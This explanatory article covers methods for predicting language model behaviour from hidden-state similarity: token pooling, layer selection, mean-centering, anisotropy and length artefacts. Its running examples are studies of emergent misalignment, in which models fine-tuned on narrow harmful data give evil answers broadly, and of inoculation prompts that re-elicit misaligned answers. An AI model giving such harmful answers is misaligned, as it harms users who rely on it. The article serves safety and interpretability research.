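# Choosing layers and centering when hidden-state similarity is used to predict language model behavior

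## What a hidden-state similarity analysis measures and where its choices lie

A hidden-state similarity analysis compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model computes internally as it processes different texts. Researchers use it to predict behavior, on the assumption that prompts which produce similar internal states will get similar answers. One recent use is to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the prompts whose hidden states in the original model were closest to those of the fine-tuning data got the most harmful answers after fine-tuning.

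Anyone repeating such a study has to choose which vectors to extract from the model, how to combine them and how to compare them. Little in the theory of language models determines these choices, and the results can depend heavily on them.

### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding depends only on the token. "Bank" starts from the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, and only the layers that follow add information from the surrounding words, as *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) explains.

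Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention at a given position takes its input only from that position and the ones before it, so the last token of a prompt is the only one whose vector can reflect the whole prompt.

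A hidden state, or activation, is the residual stream at one token after one layer. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used eight open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 640 hidden states in that model, or about 2.6 million numbers.

Retrieving hidden states takes some care. Many researchers run open models with software from the company Hugging Face. According to its *Transformers documentation*, the software returns one set of vectors for the embeddings plus one for each layer. A 32-layer model therefore yields 33 sets, with the embeddings numbered 0. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs* page, some models also normalize the last hidden state before returning it, so two outputs that should hold the same final-layer vectors can differ.

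### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two hidden states is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

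If b doubles to (8, 6), its cosine with a is still 0.96, because cosine depends only on direction. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance from a grows from about 1.4 to about 5.4. A researcher who picks cosine assumes that the length of a hidden state carries nothing relevant to behavior, but whether that is true is an empirical question.

Even unrelated texts have hidden states with a high cosine similarity, because the vectors are spread unevenly over directions, a property called anisotropy. For one model that Li and colleagues studied, the cosines ran only from 0.95 to 0.99, so a value of 0.96 can't safely be read as "very similar". Any information is in which prompts score higher than others.

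### The steps of an analysis

The first choice in an analysis is which inputs to compare, and it can matter more than the similarity formula. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with speech models, where acoustics provides a known layout of vowels that doesn't depend on any model. Across fifteen languages, trained speech models matched that layout better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545. Swapping which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number constant, changed this advantage by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories hardly affected it. These effect sizes need not carry over to text prompts, but there too the inputs are selected before any metric is applied, and no property of the metric can repair a poor selection.

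The next step is to choose a layer and one or more token positions at which to read the hidden state. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, read it at the final token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, so that the answer could not influence the vector. Li and colleagues recorded it at that position and also averaged it over the response tokens.

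Such an average is a form of pooling, which turns many hidden states into one. Pooling can also combine hidden states from different contexts. In one condition, Schiekiera and colleagues represented each word by its average hidden state across 50 sentences from the web.

The analyst may then subtract the mean vector of some set of inputs (mean-centering), or remove or rescale a few directions that account for an outsized share of the vectors' size or variance. Either operation changes the resulting similarities. Centering also requires choosing which inputs to average.

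After that the analyst compares the vectors, with cosine, Euclidean distance or some other metric, and relates the result to a score for behavior. Li and colleagues had a second language model grade each answer for evilness from 0 to 100. Kwon and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The relationship is usually reported as a correlation, either Pearson's, which measures how well a straight line fits, or Spearman's, which uses only the rank order. Li and colleagues first sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of at most 20 and averaged the evilness within each bin. Their correlations therefore describe bins, and averaging removes much of the scatter between single prompts.

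### Measuring against a reference, or comparing all pairs

Studies of this kind mostly follow one of two designs, and the steps above play out differently in each.

A reference design scores each prompt by its similarity to a fixed point. Li and colleagues used the average hidden state of the fine-tuning prompts (their centroid) as that point, and measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Over 12 combinations of model and training set, the average Spearman correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. For the same models before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the pattern was not simply a property of the prompts.

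Kwon and colleagues applied the design to inoculation prompting. This is a training method that puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." in front of every harmful training example, so that the model ties the bad behavior to the instruction and behaves normally without it. Other instructions can nevertheless bring the behavior back. To predict which ones, they scored each instruction t by

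score(t) = the average, over a set of questions q, of cos( h(q, t), μ )

where h(q, t) is the hidden state at the end of the prompt and μ is the mean hidden state of the training examples with the inoculation instruction attached. The Spearman correlation with the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a 14-billion one. Similarity between the texts of the instructions, measured with a separate embedding model, reached 0.67 and 0.51. They also tried a different reference, the hidden state that the inoculation instruction produces on the same question, which holds the content of the question constant, and found a similar pattern.

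An all-pairs design compares every item with every other, without treating any one as the reference, and tests whether items that are close together inside the model are also close together in its behavior. The standard tool is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists set out in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) as a way to relate brain recordings, behavior and computational models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe three steps: obtaining an activity pattern for every item, computing the dissimilarity of every pair of items, and correlating the resulting table with a table of the same pairs from another source. Because RSA compares only the tables, nobody has to work out which dimension of a hidden state corresponds to which feature of the behavior.

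Schiekiera and colleagues built one such table from hidden states for 5,000 nouns and another from the model's own word choices. In the forced-choice task, for instance, the model saw a cue word with 16 candidates and picked the two most related to it. Two cues count as behaviorally similar if the model makes similar picks for both. For each layer they then computed

r(ℓ) = the correlation, over pairs of words i < j, of hidden-state similarity(i, j) with behavioral similarity(i, j)

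The designs also differ in apparent sample size. N items make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 5,000 nouns make about 12.5 million, of which Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000. The pairs are not independent, because each noun appears in 4,999 of the full set. Kriegeskorte and Kievit therefore describe a test that shuffles the item labels rather than the individual pairs. A reference design has one data point per prompt, so it can have very few points. Kwon and colleagues, for example, list 18 instructions for the misalignment experiment.

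### Outcome-blind and tuned choices

Suppose a small study uses a model with 32 layers and considers whether to center, three pooling rules (last prompt token, average over the prompt, average over the response) and three metrics (cosine, Euclidean distance, dot product). These choices can be combined in 32 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 576 ways, each of which is called a specification. One more yes-or-no choice, such as whether to remove a dominant direction, doubles the count to 1,152. The specifications aren't independent, since the hidden states of neighboring layers share most of the sum in the residual stream, but with this many to choose from, the best one can look good by chance.

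Readers of a study need to know how the researchers arrived at the specification they report. A choice is outcome-blind if it follows from the research question or from a criterion that doesn't use the behavior to be predicted. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with respondents in a housing survey and added an exploratory representational similarity analysis. They chose the pooling rule and the layer, at 75% of the model's depth, in advance and used other layers only as a check. An outcome-blind choice can still depend on other properties of the data. For example, Schiekiera and colleagues centered their vectors because hidden states are anisotropic, which can be observed without any behavioral scores.

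A choice is tuned when a researcher makes it because it predicted the behavior best. Kwon and colleagues selected the layer with the highest observed Spearman correlation. For misalignment, this was layer 16 in the smaller model and layer 32 in the larger. Li and colleagues also show the best-correlating layer, along with the full layer sweep. Kwon and colleagues measured similarity and behavior on separate questions, so shared question content can't explain the correlation. But this doesn't make the layer choice independent of the behavior results, because they correlate across instructions, not questions. The caption to their layer sweep mentions a held-out set of instructions, but the appendix lists only one set per behavior, so it is unclear how much the reported correlations rely on instructions that weren't used to choose the layer.

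Tuning is fine if the result is then tested on new data. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to predict before generation whether shortcut cues in a physics problem would sway a model. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. In a sweep over layers, the best probe for a single version of each problem was at layer 16, with an AUROC of 0.747. A layer-16 probe, frozen after training, then scored 0.820 on fifteen groups of problems that the researchers built afterwards. The search over layers cannot have inflated that second score, though part of it comes from telling two types of cue apart, and fifteen groups is a small sample.

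A choice made without seeing the outcomes can still be a bad one. Cai and colleagues followed their plan, and their result was still unstable across layers. Euclidean distance is a reasonable metric to fix in advance, but for Gemma-3, a Google model, fine-tuned on insecure code, it reverses the finding of Li and colleagues, so that prompts farther from the training data appear to draw more evil answers. The hidden states in that model point in nearly the same direction but vary widely in length, around an average of about 62,000. Distance from the centroid therefore tracks length almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99 across bins), and longer vectors happened to go with more evil answers. An analyst who had preregistered Euclidean distance would have been protected from a charge of cherry-picking but would still have reported a relationship with the wrong sign.

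### Correlation and cause

Even if the choices are sound and the correlation holds on new prompts, the compared features may not cause the behavior. Kwon and colleagues state this limit for their own results, as do Schiekiera and colleagues.

Similarity can stand in for another property of the prompts. Li and colleagues checked how open-ended each prompt was, since a request for a poem leaves more room for an evil answer than a request for a translation. The more open-ended prompts lay closer to the centroid for the medical, financial and extreme-sports training sets, so part of the correlation in those settings may reflect open-endedness. They found no similarly strong link for insecure code, so open-endedness alone cannot explain the pattern there.

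Hidden states can also be similar when the model doesn't show the predicted behavior. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) matched the hidden states of a model's responses to those of its training documents. One response that resembled reasoning documents restated the task and listed steps but never calculated the answer.

A prediction can be useful even if we don't know what causes the behavior, for example to decide which prompts a safety team should test first. But it is likely to fail when something changes the hidden states in a way the original prompts did not. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to eight questions, which left their meaning mostly intact but substantially changed both the hidden states and how evil the answers were. Distance to the training data then barely predicted the evilness of the answers, with correlations between −0.06 and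 −0.12 in three models. If distance itself caused the behavior, the correlation should have persisted.

Showing that a hidden state causes a behavior requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the behavior changes. Li and colleagues did this for a "misalignment direction", a vector that other researchers had proposed as a common source of the harmful answers. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the direction extracted from that same model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction extracted from a related model, trained on insecure code, raised the rate to 15.28%. These results show that the two directions have causal effects in that model, but they don't establish whether closeness to the training centroid has any causal role.

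## Choosing which tokens to read and how to pool them

Most analyses need one vector per text, so the analyst must either use one token's hidden state or combine several. With causal attention, a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the five common options differ in what the vector can reflect.

| Hidden states used | What the vector can reflect | Question it suits |
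|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The whole prompt, just before the answer starts | What will the model do with this prompt? |
| Mean over prompt tokens | All parts of the prompt, but mostly from incomplete context | What is the prompt about, and in what style? |
| Mean over response tokens | The prompt and the answer up to each token | What is the model doing while it answers? |
| Tokens of a target word | The word and the text before it | How does the model represent the word here? |
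| Average over many contexts | What a word's hidden states have in common | How does the model represent the word in general? |

### Reading the prompt

*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) argues for reading the last token because an average includes earlier tokens, whose vectors depend on only the beginning of the prompt. In a chat model, the last token usually belongs to the fixed template that opens the answer. It is then the same for every prompt, so any difference between two vectors comes from the context. In plain text, one passage may end in a period and another in a noun, so part of the difference between their vectors will come only from the different final tokens.

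Mean pooling gives every token equal weight. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), this keeps widespread signals visible but dilutes those that appear in only a few tokens. Mean pooling also discards the spread of the token vectors. As a result, two texts with different distributions of token vectors but similar averages become hard to tell apart, as *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes.

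*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), the largest comparison of pooling rules, found only a small gap between the mean and the last token. It tested 19 rules on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using classifiers trained to detect 17 properties of a text, such as academic tone or toxicity, from the pooled vector. The mean reached an average AUROC of 0.770 and the last token 0.764. The first token scored 0.502, no better than guessing, as expected for a position with no access to the rest of the passage. The best rule, a hierarchical form of window pooling, reached 0.780. On properties of medium difficulty, it beat the last token by more, between 0.042 and 0.113.

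Pooling probably affects cosine similarity more than these figures show. A trained classifier can learn to ignore uninformative directions, but cosine similarity includes every direction, weighted by the size of the hidden states' components along it. Two pooling rules can therefore yield equally good classifiers but different cosine rankings of the same prompts.

No single rule works best everywhere. A third option, max pooling, takes the highest value in each dimension across the tokens. *Measuring Concept Content* scored sentences for environmental, social and governance content, and found that the last token worked best for the environmental task and max pooling for the social and governance tasks. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token in every comparison, but the researchers had fitted their directions at the last token,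 which put max pooling at a disadvantage.

### Reading the response

Each response token can draw on the prompt and the answer so far. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. They tested whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to images that a separate vision model represented as similar. Agreement was 0.410 for the mean over generated tokens and 0.184 for prompt tokens. Averaging prompt tokens did no better than reading a single token near the end of the prompt. Averaging generated tokens gave higher agreement than any single generated token. This gain vanished when the researchers shuffled the captions and images, so noise reduction alone can't explain it. The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of response tokens, because it used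 the final layer by default and prompt tokens did best at intermediate layers.

The drawback of using response tokens to predict behavior is that they contain the behavior. If a model gives an evil answer, the hidden states of that answer reflect evil text, so their similarity to evil training examples is partly a result of the behavior being predicted. This circularity is much weaker if the responses come from the original model and the behavior is measured in the fine-tuned one. Otherwise the last prompt token is the safer choice, which is why Kwon and colleagues stopped there.

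It also matters who wrote the response. Wang and colleagues ran text from a weaker model, OLMo3-7B, through Qwen3. As they averaged over more tokens, agreement with the images first rose and then fell, whereas with Qwen3's own text it kept rising. In one example, OLMo3's text mistakenly placed a Dublin power station in Ontario. In the reverse swap, OLMo3's hidden states agreed better with the images on Qwen3's text than on OLMo3's own. So when an analyst compares a model's own answers with training answers written by people or by another model, some of the difference is likely to come from authorship.

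### Reading a word

For questions about a single word, the analyst can choose to read the hidden states at that word's tokens only. In "the bank by the river", the state at "bank" cannot reflect "river", which comes later, so any context needed to identify the word's meaning has to come before the word. If the tokenizer splits the word, only the state at its last piece is computed from the whole word, and averaging the pieces mixes in states computed from a fragment.

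Averaging a word's hidden states over many sentences, as Schiekiera and colleagues did with 50 per noun, reduces the influence of any one sentence. It also blends an ambiguous word's senses in proportion to how often the sentences use each one. In their study, averaging also changed which layer's hidden states best matched behavior. Every word needs the same number of sentences, because an average over 50 is less noisy than an average over five, which alone tends to raise its cosines.

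### Why the first token can spoil an average

In many models, a few entries of certain hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest, most often at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured values of 2,622 and 1,547 in LLaMA2-7B, compared with a median of 0.2. These large values hardly changed with the input.

Those two values can dominate a mean over tokens. If both are at the first token, its vector has a length of about 3,040, while an ordinary token's vector has a length of roughly 20, assuming that its 4,096 entries follow a normal distribution. In a 20-token prompt, the first token contributes 3,040/20 = 152 to the length of the mean, and the others together contribute at most about 19. Two prompts with nothing else in common would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

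In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for practically any pair of words, including random ones, until he left out the first position.

Ordinary tokens can also have massive hidden-state values, so leaving out special tokens is not enough. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, which has no start-of-sequence token, the first ordinary token's hidden state became massive and pointed in almost the same direction whatever the input. A single-token word given to such a model on its own would occupy that position, so its hidden state would reveal little about the word. Leaving out the first position isn't always enough either, since LLaMA2-7B also has massive values at the first period or line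 break, and Mixtral-8x7B at words such as "and" and "of". These tokens can be found by computing the length of every token's vector and looking for outliers.

The distortion also varies with depth. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the massive values in Qwen3 8B appear in layer 7 and that the last two layers, 35 and 36, cancel them. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found the same concentration in the middle layers of models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. An analyst who averages over all tokens and then compares layers could mistake the appearance of these values for a change in how the model represents the texts.

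### The length effect

Even without outliers, a mean over tokens depends on the number of tokens. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive this from a simple model of anisotropy in which every token's hidden state is a shared vector μ plus independent random noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions.

Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged, while the variance of the noise falls to σ²/n per dimension. The expected squared length of the mean is therefore

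‖μ‖² + σ²d/n = ‖μ‖² (1 + r/n), where r = σ²d/‖μ‖²

The ratio r compares the energy (squared length) of the noise in one token with that of the shared vector. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the noise terms cancel on average in the dot product, which leaves ‖μ‖². Dividing by the two lengths gives

expected cosine ≈ 1 / [ √(1 + r/m) √(1 + r/n) ]

The result rises with both m and n. Longer texts look more alike because their averages lie closer to the shared vector, even though the texts have nothing in common.

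Mitra and Kumar simulated this with ‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1 and d = 4,096, which gives r = 4,096/100 ≈ 41. The table applies the formula to r ≈ 41 and to r = 1, where two single tokens have an expected cosine of 0.5.

| Token counts | Shorter/longer | Expected cosine, r ≈ 41 | Expected cosine, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.990 |
| 100 and 30 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.979 |
| 30 and 30 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.968 |
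| 100 and 333 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.994 |

The simulated vectors are much less anisotropic than those of a typical language model. Mitra and Kumar assume that the shared vector is far longer than the noise, which would make r much smaller than 1, and they cite evidence that cosines between random tokens often exceed 0.5. At r = 1 the differences shrink to about 0.01 or 0.02. Differences this small can still reorder prompts when all cosines lie between 0.95 and 0.99, as in the example from Li and colleagues.

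Mitra and Kumar tested real models using 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Other researchers had reported that code models represent different programming languages in a Python-like way. They measured this with "Python proximity", which is a language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the other languages. In four code models, the length ratio (the shorter token count divided by the longer) alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in Python proximity. Syntax-tree depth and the share of tokens the programs had in common explained almost no additional variance. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

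They then replaced cosine with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two matrices X and Y whose rows correspond to each other:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each row was a token that appeared in both programs, so nothing was pooled. For CodeLlama-7B, the share of variance the regression explained fell from 72% to 13%, and the standardized coefficient of the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. Mitra and Kumar conclude that mean-pooled cosine made Python falsely appear to be a hub because Python programs have fewer tokens, and that CKA corrects this.

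### Where the interpretation fails

The formula contradicts the first half of that conclusion. Cosine rises with length, so Python's short programs should make it look less similar to the other languages. With r at 41, a 60-token Python program and a 100-token Java program have an expected cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.71 for two 100-token programs. The positive coefficient is consistent with this, since Python's shorter length should lower its similarity less when its programs are closer in length to the others. If Python still looks like a hub, length cannot be the reason under this model.

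Length ratio is also the wrong variable. In the table above, a ratio of 0.3 appears with cosines of both 0.55 and 0.79, and a ratio of 1 with both 0.71 and 0.42. In the simulation, the printed recipe gives the second text between 100 and 333 tokens, so the more unequal pairs should have the higher cosines.

Mitra and Kumar also state that the effect of length grows with anisotropy, but a stronger shared vector makes r smaller, which can weaken the effect. For two texts of equal length n, the expected cosine is n/(n + r). This is most sensitive to a proportional change in length when r is about equal to n, and becomes insensitive when r is much smaller or much larger than n. In their test of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, length explained less than 1% of the variance in mean-pooled similarity. They attribute this to low anisotropy and a small r, but low anisotropy means a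 large r. The result could still fit the formula, but only if r is far larger than the number of tokens in a caption.

Mitra and Kumar's account of CKA has a similar problem. They call it invariant to invertible linear transformations and treat a shift along μ as one of these. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA for neural networks, shows that linear CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but not to every invertible linear map, and adding a constant vector isn't a linear map. CKA ignores such a shift only if the analyst first subtracts each column's mean, as Kornblith and colleagues assume and *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) explains. Mitra and Kumar's formula omits this step, and they say in their limitations section that linear CKA is not translation-invariant.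 Without centering, a large shared vector pushes CKA toward 1. This could be why Mistral-7B scored 0.9997 for both language pairs, which Mitra and Kumar take as evidence of genuine convergence.

Having too few rows can also inflate similarity. The comparisons required only three shared tokens per pair, while the hidden states have thousands of dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA tends toward 1 in such cases, even for random, unrelated data, and describes a debiased version. Another correction estimates the chance level by permutation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the two corrections agree closely.

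The change of sign is therefore weak evidence. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is equivalent to an older statistic, the RV coefficient. Yet Mitra and Kumar report a length coefficient of +0.51 for RV and −0.37 for CKA on the same problems, so the two calculations must have differed in their inputs or preprocessing. Even a reliable negative coefficient would not make Python an outlier, because the hub claim is about average proximity, not how proximity changes with length.

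Mean-pooled cosine still depends on token counts when hidden states share a large component. In the four code models, the association is strong and in the direction the formula predicts. It is unclear how much of it is an artifact, because programs of similar length may also have similar content. Mitra and Kumar do not say whether they included the first token in the average. This matters because the first token has a weight of 1/n in the mean of n tokens, so one with massive activations would make short texts look more alike, which is the opposite of the effect they derived.

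### Controlling for length

Analysts still use mean-pooled cosine on texts of different lengths. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) used it in *LinguaMap* to compare English prompts with their translations, and defended it as robust even when tokenization differs substantially. Their main finding was that similarity rises in early layers and declines in the last ones. Length alone can't explain this, because each prompt has the same number of tokens at every layer. Length is more likely to affect differences between languages at a given layer, because some languages need more tokens for the same content.

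Prompt length can also bias a study that scores prompts against a reference. If the reference averages enough tokens to make its own noise negligible, a prompt of m tokens has an expected cosine of 1/√(1 + r/m) with it. At r = 1, that is 0.953 for 10 tokens and 0.990 for 50. If longer prompts also happened to get more misaligned answers, similarity would appear to predict misalignment even if the hidden states contained nothing relevant to it.

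Subtracting the mean helps with only part of this. With μ removed, two unrelated texts have an expected cosine of about 0 at any length. Related texts still share a component that reflects their common content, and the formula now applies to that smaller component. If its energy is a tenth of μ's, r goes from 1 to 10. The expected cosine is then 0.91 for two related texts of 100 tokens, but only 0.83 if one has 100 tokens and the other has 30. The shorter text's average is noisier, so the text looks less related than it is.

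The most direct remedy is to match lengths. Agarwal limited nearly all passages to between 300 and 500 tokens, and allowed a difference of at most 25 tokens between a passage and its rewritten version. Wang and colleagues averaged over 128 generated tokens in their main experiments. Lengths have to match across the whole set of texts, not only within each pair, because two 30-token prompts have a lower expected cosine than two 100-token prompts.

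If matching would discard too many prompts, length can go into the analysis as a covariate instead. When r is small compared with the token counts, the formula gives an expected cosine of about 1 − (r/2)(1/m + 1/n), so the covariate should be 1/m + 1/n for a pair of texts and 1/m for prompts scored against a fixed reference. But length may be tied to a real cause of the behavior, in which case the adjustment also removes some real signal. For instance, open-ended requests may be shorter than specific ones.

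The third remedy is to report a second pooling rule, ideally the last token alongside the mean, because the last token involves no averaging. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used the last token in all its main experiments and reported the alternatives in an appendix. The mean detected sentiment slightly better in all three models, by 0.006 to 0.015 AUROC, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Length can affect last-token similarity too. In Mitra and Kumar's test of CLIP, caption length explained 21% of the variance in similarity when they read the end-of-text token, so token counts belong in the report whichever rule the analyst chooses.

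## Subtracting the mean before comparing directions

Anisotropy often gives the hidden states of unrelated texts high cosine similarity, even when the texts are equally long and the analyst has left out any massive activations. Many analysts therefore subtract the mean from the hidden states before computing cosines. This changes the order of the similarities as well as their size, so it can change which prompts they predict will get harmful answers.

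### How Ethayarajh measured anisotropy

The standard measurement comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which examined the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh ran sentences from standard similarity tests through the models, kept words that appeared in at least five different contexts, and averaged the cosine similarity between randomly sampled words. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. It was above 0 in every layer of all three models except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last.

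Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's vector changes with its context, and measured this by the average cosine between the same word's vectors in different sentences. An average of 0.95 sounds high. But if two random words average 0.99, the word's own vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore adjusted each measurement:

adjusted similarity = raw similarity − average cosine of random pairs in that layer

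In this example the result is −0.04. After the adjustment, two words from the same sentence were no more alike than two random words in most GPT-2 layers.

Subtracting a baseline from the cosine differs from centering, which subtracts a vector from the hidden states. It lowers every pair's cosine in a layer by the same amount, so the ranking of the pairs and any correlation with behavior within that layer stay the same. The adjustment matters only for comparisons between layers or models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare models with very different baselines, which were above 0.90 for several Qwen models. The paper also describes a version that divides the result by 1 minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.98, a raw cosine of 0.99 then becomes 0.01/0.02 = 0.5.

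### Anisotropy in recent models

Newer models can be just as anisotropic, but they differ widely. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models and found average anisotropy between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers they examined most closely. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found much lower values for Llama and Mistral models. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared random Reddit comments using three encoders, models that turn a text into a vector.

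| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | Holmström and colleagues |
| Pythia | about 0.8 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* |
| Llama and Mistral | about 0.2 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.924 | Liu and Shu |
| BGE | 0.520 | Liu and Shu |
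| mpnet | 0.111 | Liu and Shu |

The average cosine between unrelated texts depends on which vectors are compared, even within one model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, which isn't a transformer and carries a running summary of the text from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the average cosine was 0.9999 between the final summaries and 0.453 between averages of the token outputs. A published value for a model therefore can't replace a measurement made with the same layer, position and pooling rule as the analysis.

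*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports two diagnostics for each layer. One is the random-pair cosine, averaged over 10,000 pairs. The other is the mean-norm ratio:

mean-norm ratio = ‖average of the vectors‖ / average of ‖each vector‖

A ratio near 1 indicates a dominant shared direction, while a ratio near 0 indicates an even spread. Liu and Shu show that the average cosine of many unit-length vectors is almost exactly the squared length of their mean, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.81.

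Neither number measures the shape of the cloud of vectors. A perfectly round cloud far from the origin has a high average cosine, which centering corrects completely, but centering does not change the shape of a long, thin cloud. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also reports IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the vectors use all dimensions.

Much of the anisotropy in GPT-2 comes from the hidden states' distance from the origin as a group. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the hidden states of each type of token and then averaged those averages. The length of this overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across GPT-2's layers. The distance from the overall mean to the individual token averages was about 0.8 times the mean's length in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in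 the last. If these offsets are at right angles to the mean and to each other, the expected cosines between token averages are 1/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.61 and 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92. These are close to what Ethayarajh had measured on individual words.

### What centering changes

Suppose that every hidden state is the sum of a large shared vector M and a smaller offset at right angles to M. For two states M + a and M + b,

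cos(M + a, M + b) = (‖M‖² + a · b) / ( √(‖M‖² + ‖a‖²) √(‖M‖² + ‖b‖²) )

When M is much longer than the offsets, this is approximately

1 − ‖a − b‖² / (2‖M‖²)

Raw cosine therefore ranks pairs by the distance between their offsets. Subtracting the mean M changes the cosine to a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which ranks pairs by the angle between the offsets a and b, regardless of their lengths.

The two rankings can be opposite. Take three hidden states:

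q = (10, 1, 0), p = (10, 3, 0), s = (10, 0, 1)

Here M is (10, 0, 0). The offsets of q and p point the same way but have different lengths. The squared distance between them is 4, so the approximation gives q and p a cosine of 0.98. The offsets of q and s are equally long and at right angles. The squared distance between them is 2, so the approximation gives q and s a cosine of 0.99.

| Vector subtracted | cos(q, p) | cos(q, s) | Closer to q |
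|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.990 | s |
| (10, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | p |
| (10, 4/3, 1/3), the mean of q, p and s | −0.55 | 0.32 | s |

The second row applies if (10, 0, 0) is the mean of some larger set of texts. If the analyst has only these three vectors and subtracts the mean of the three, s is closer to q again. So "we mean-centered the hidden states" isn't enough detail for others to repeat an analysis.

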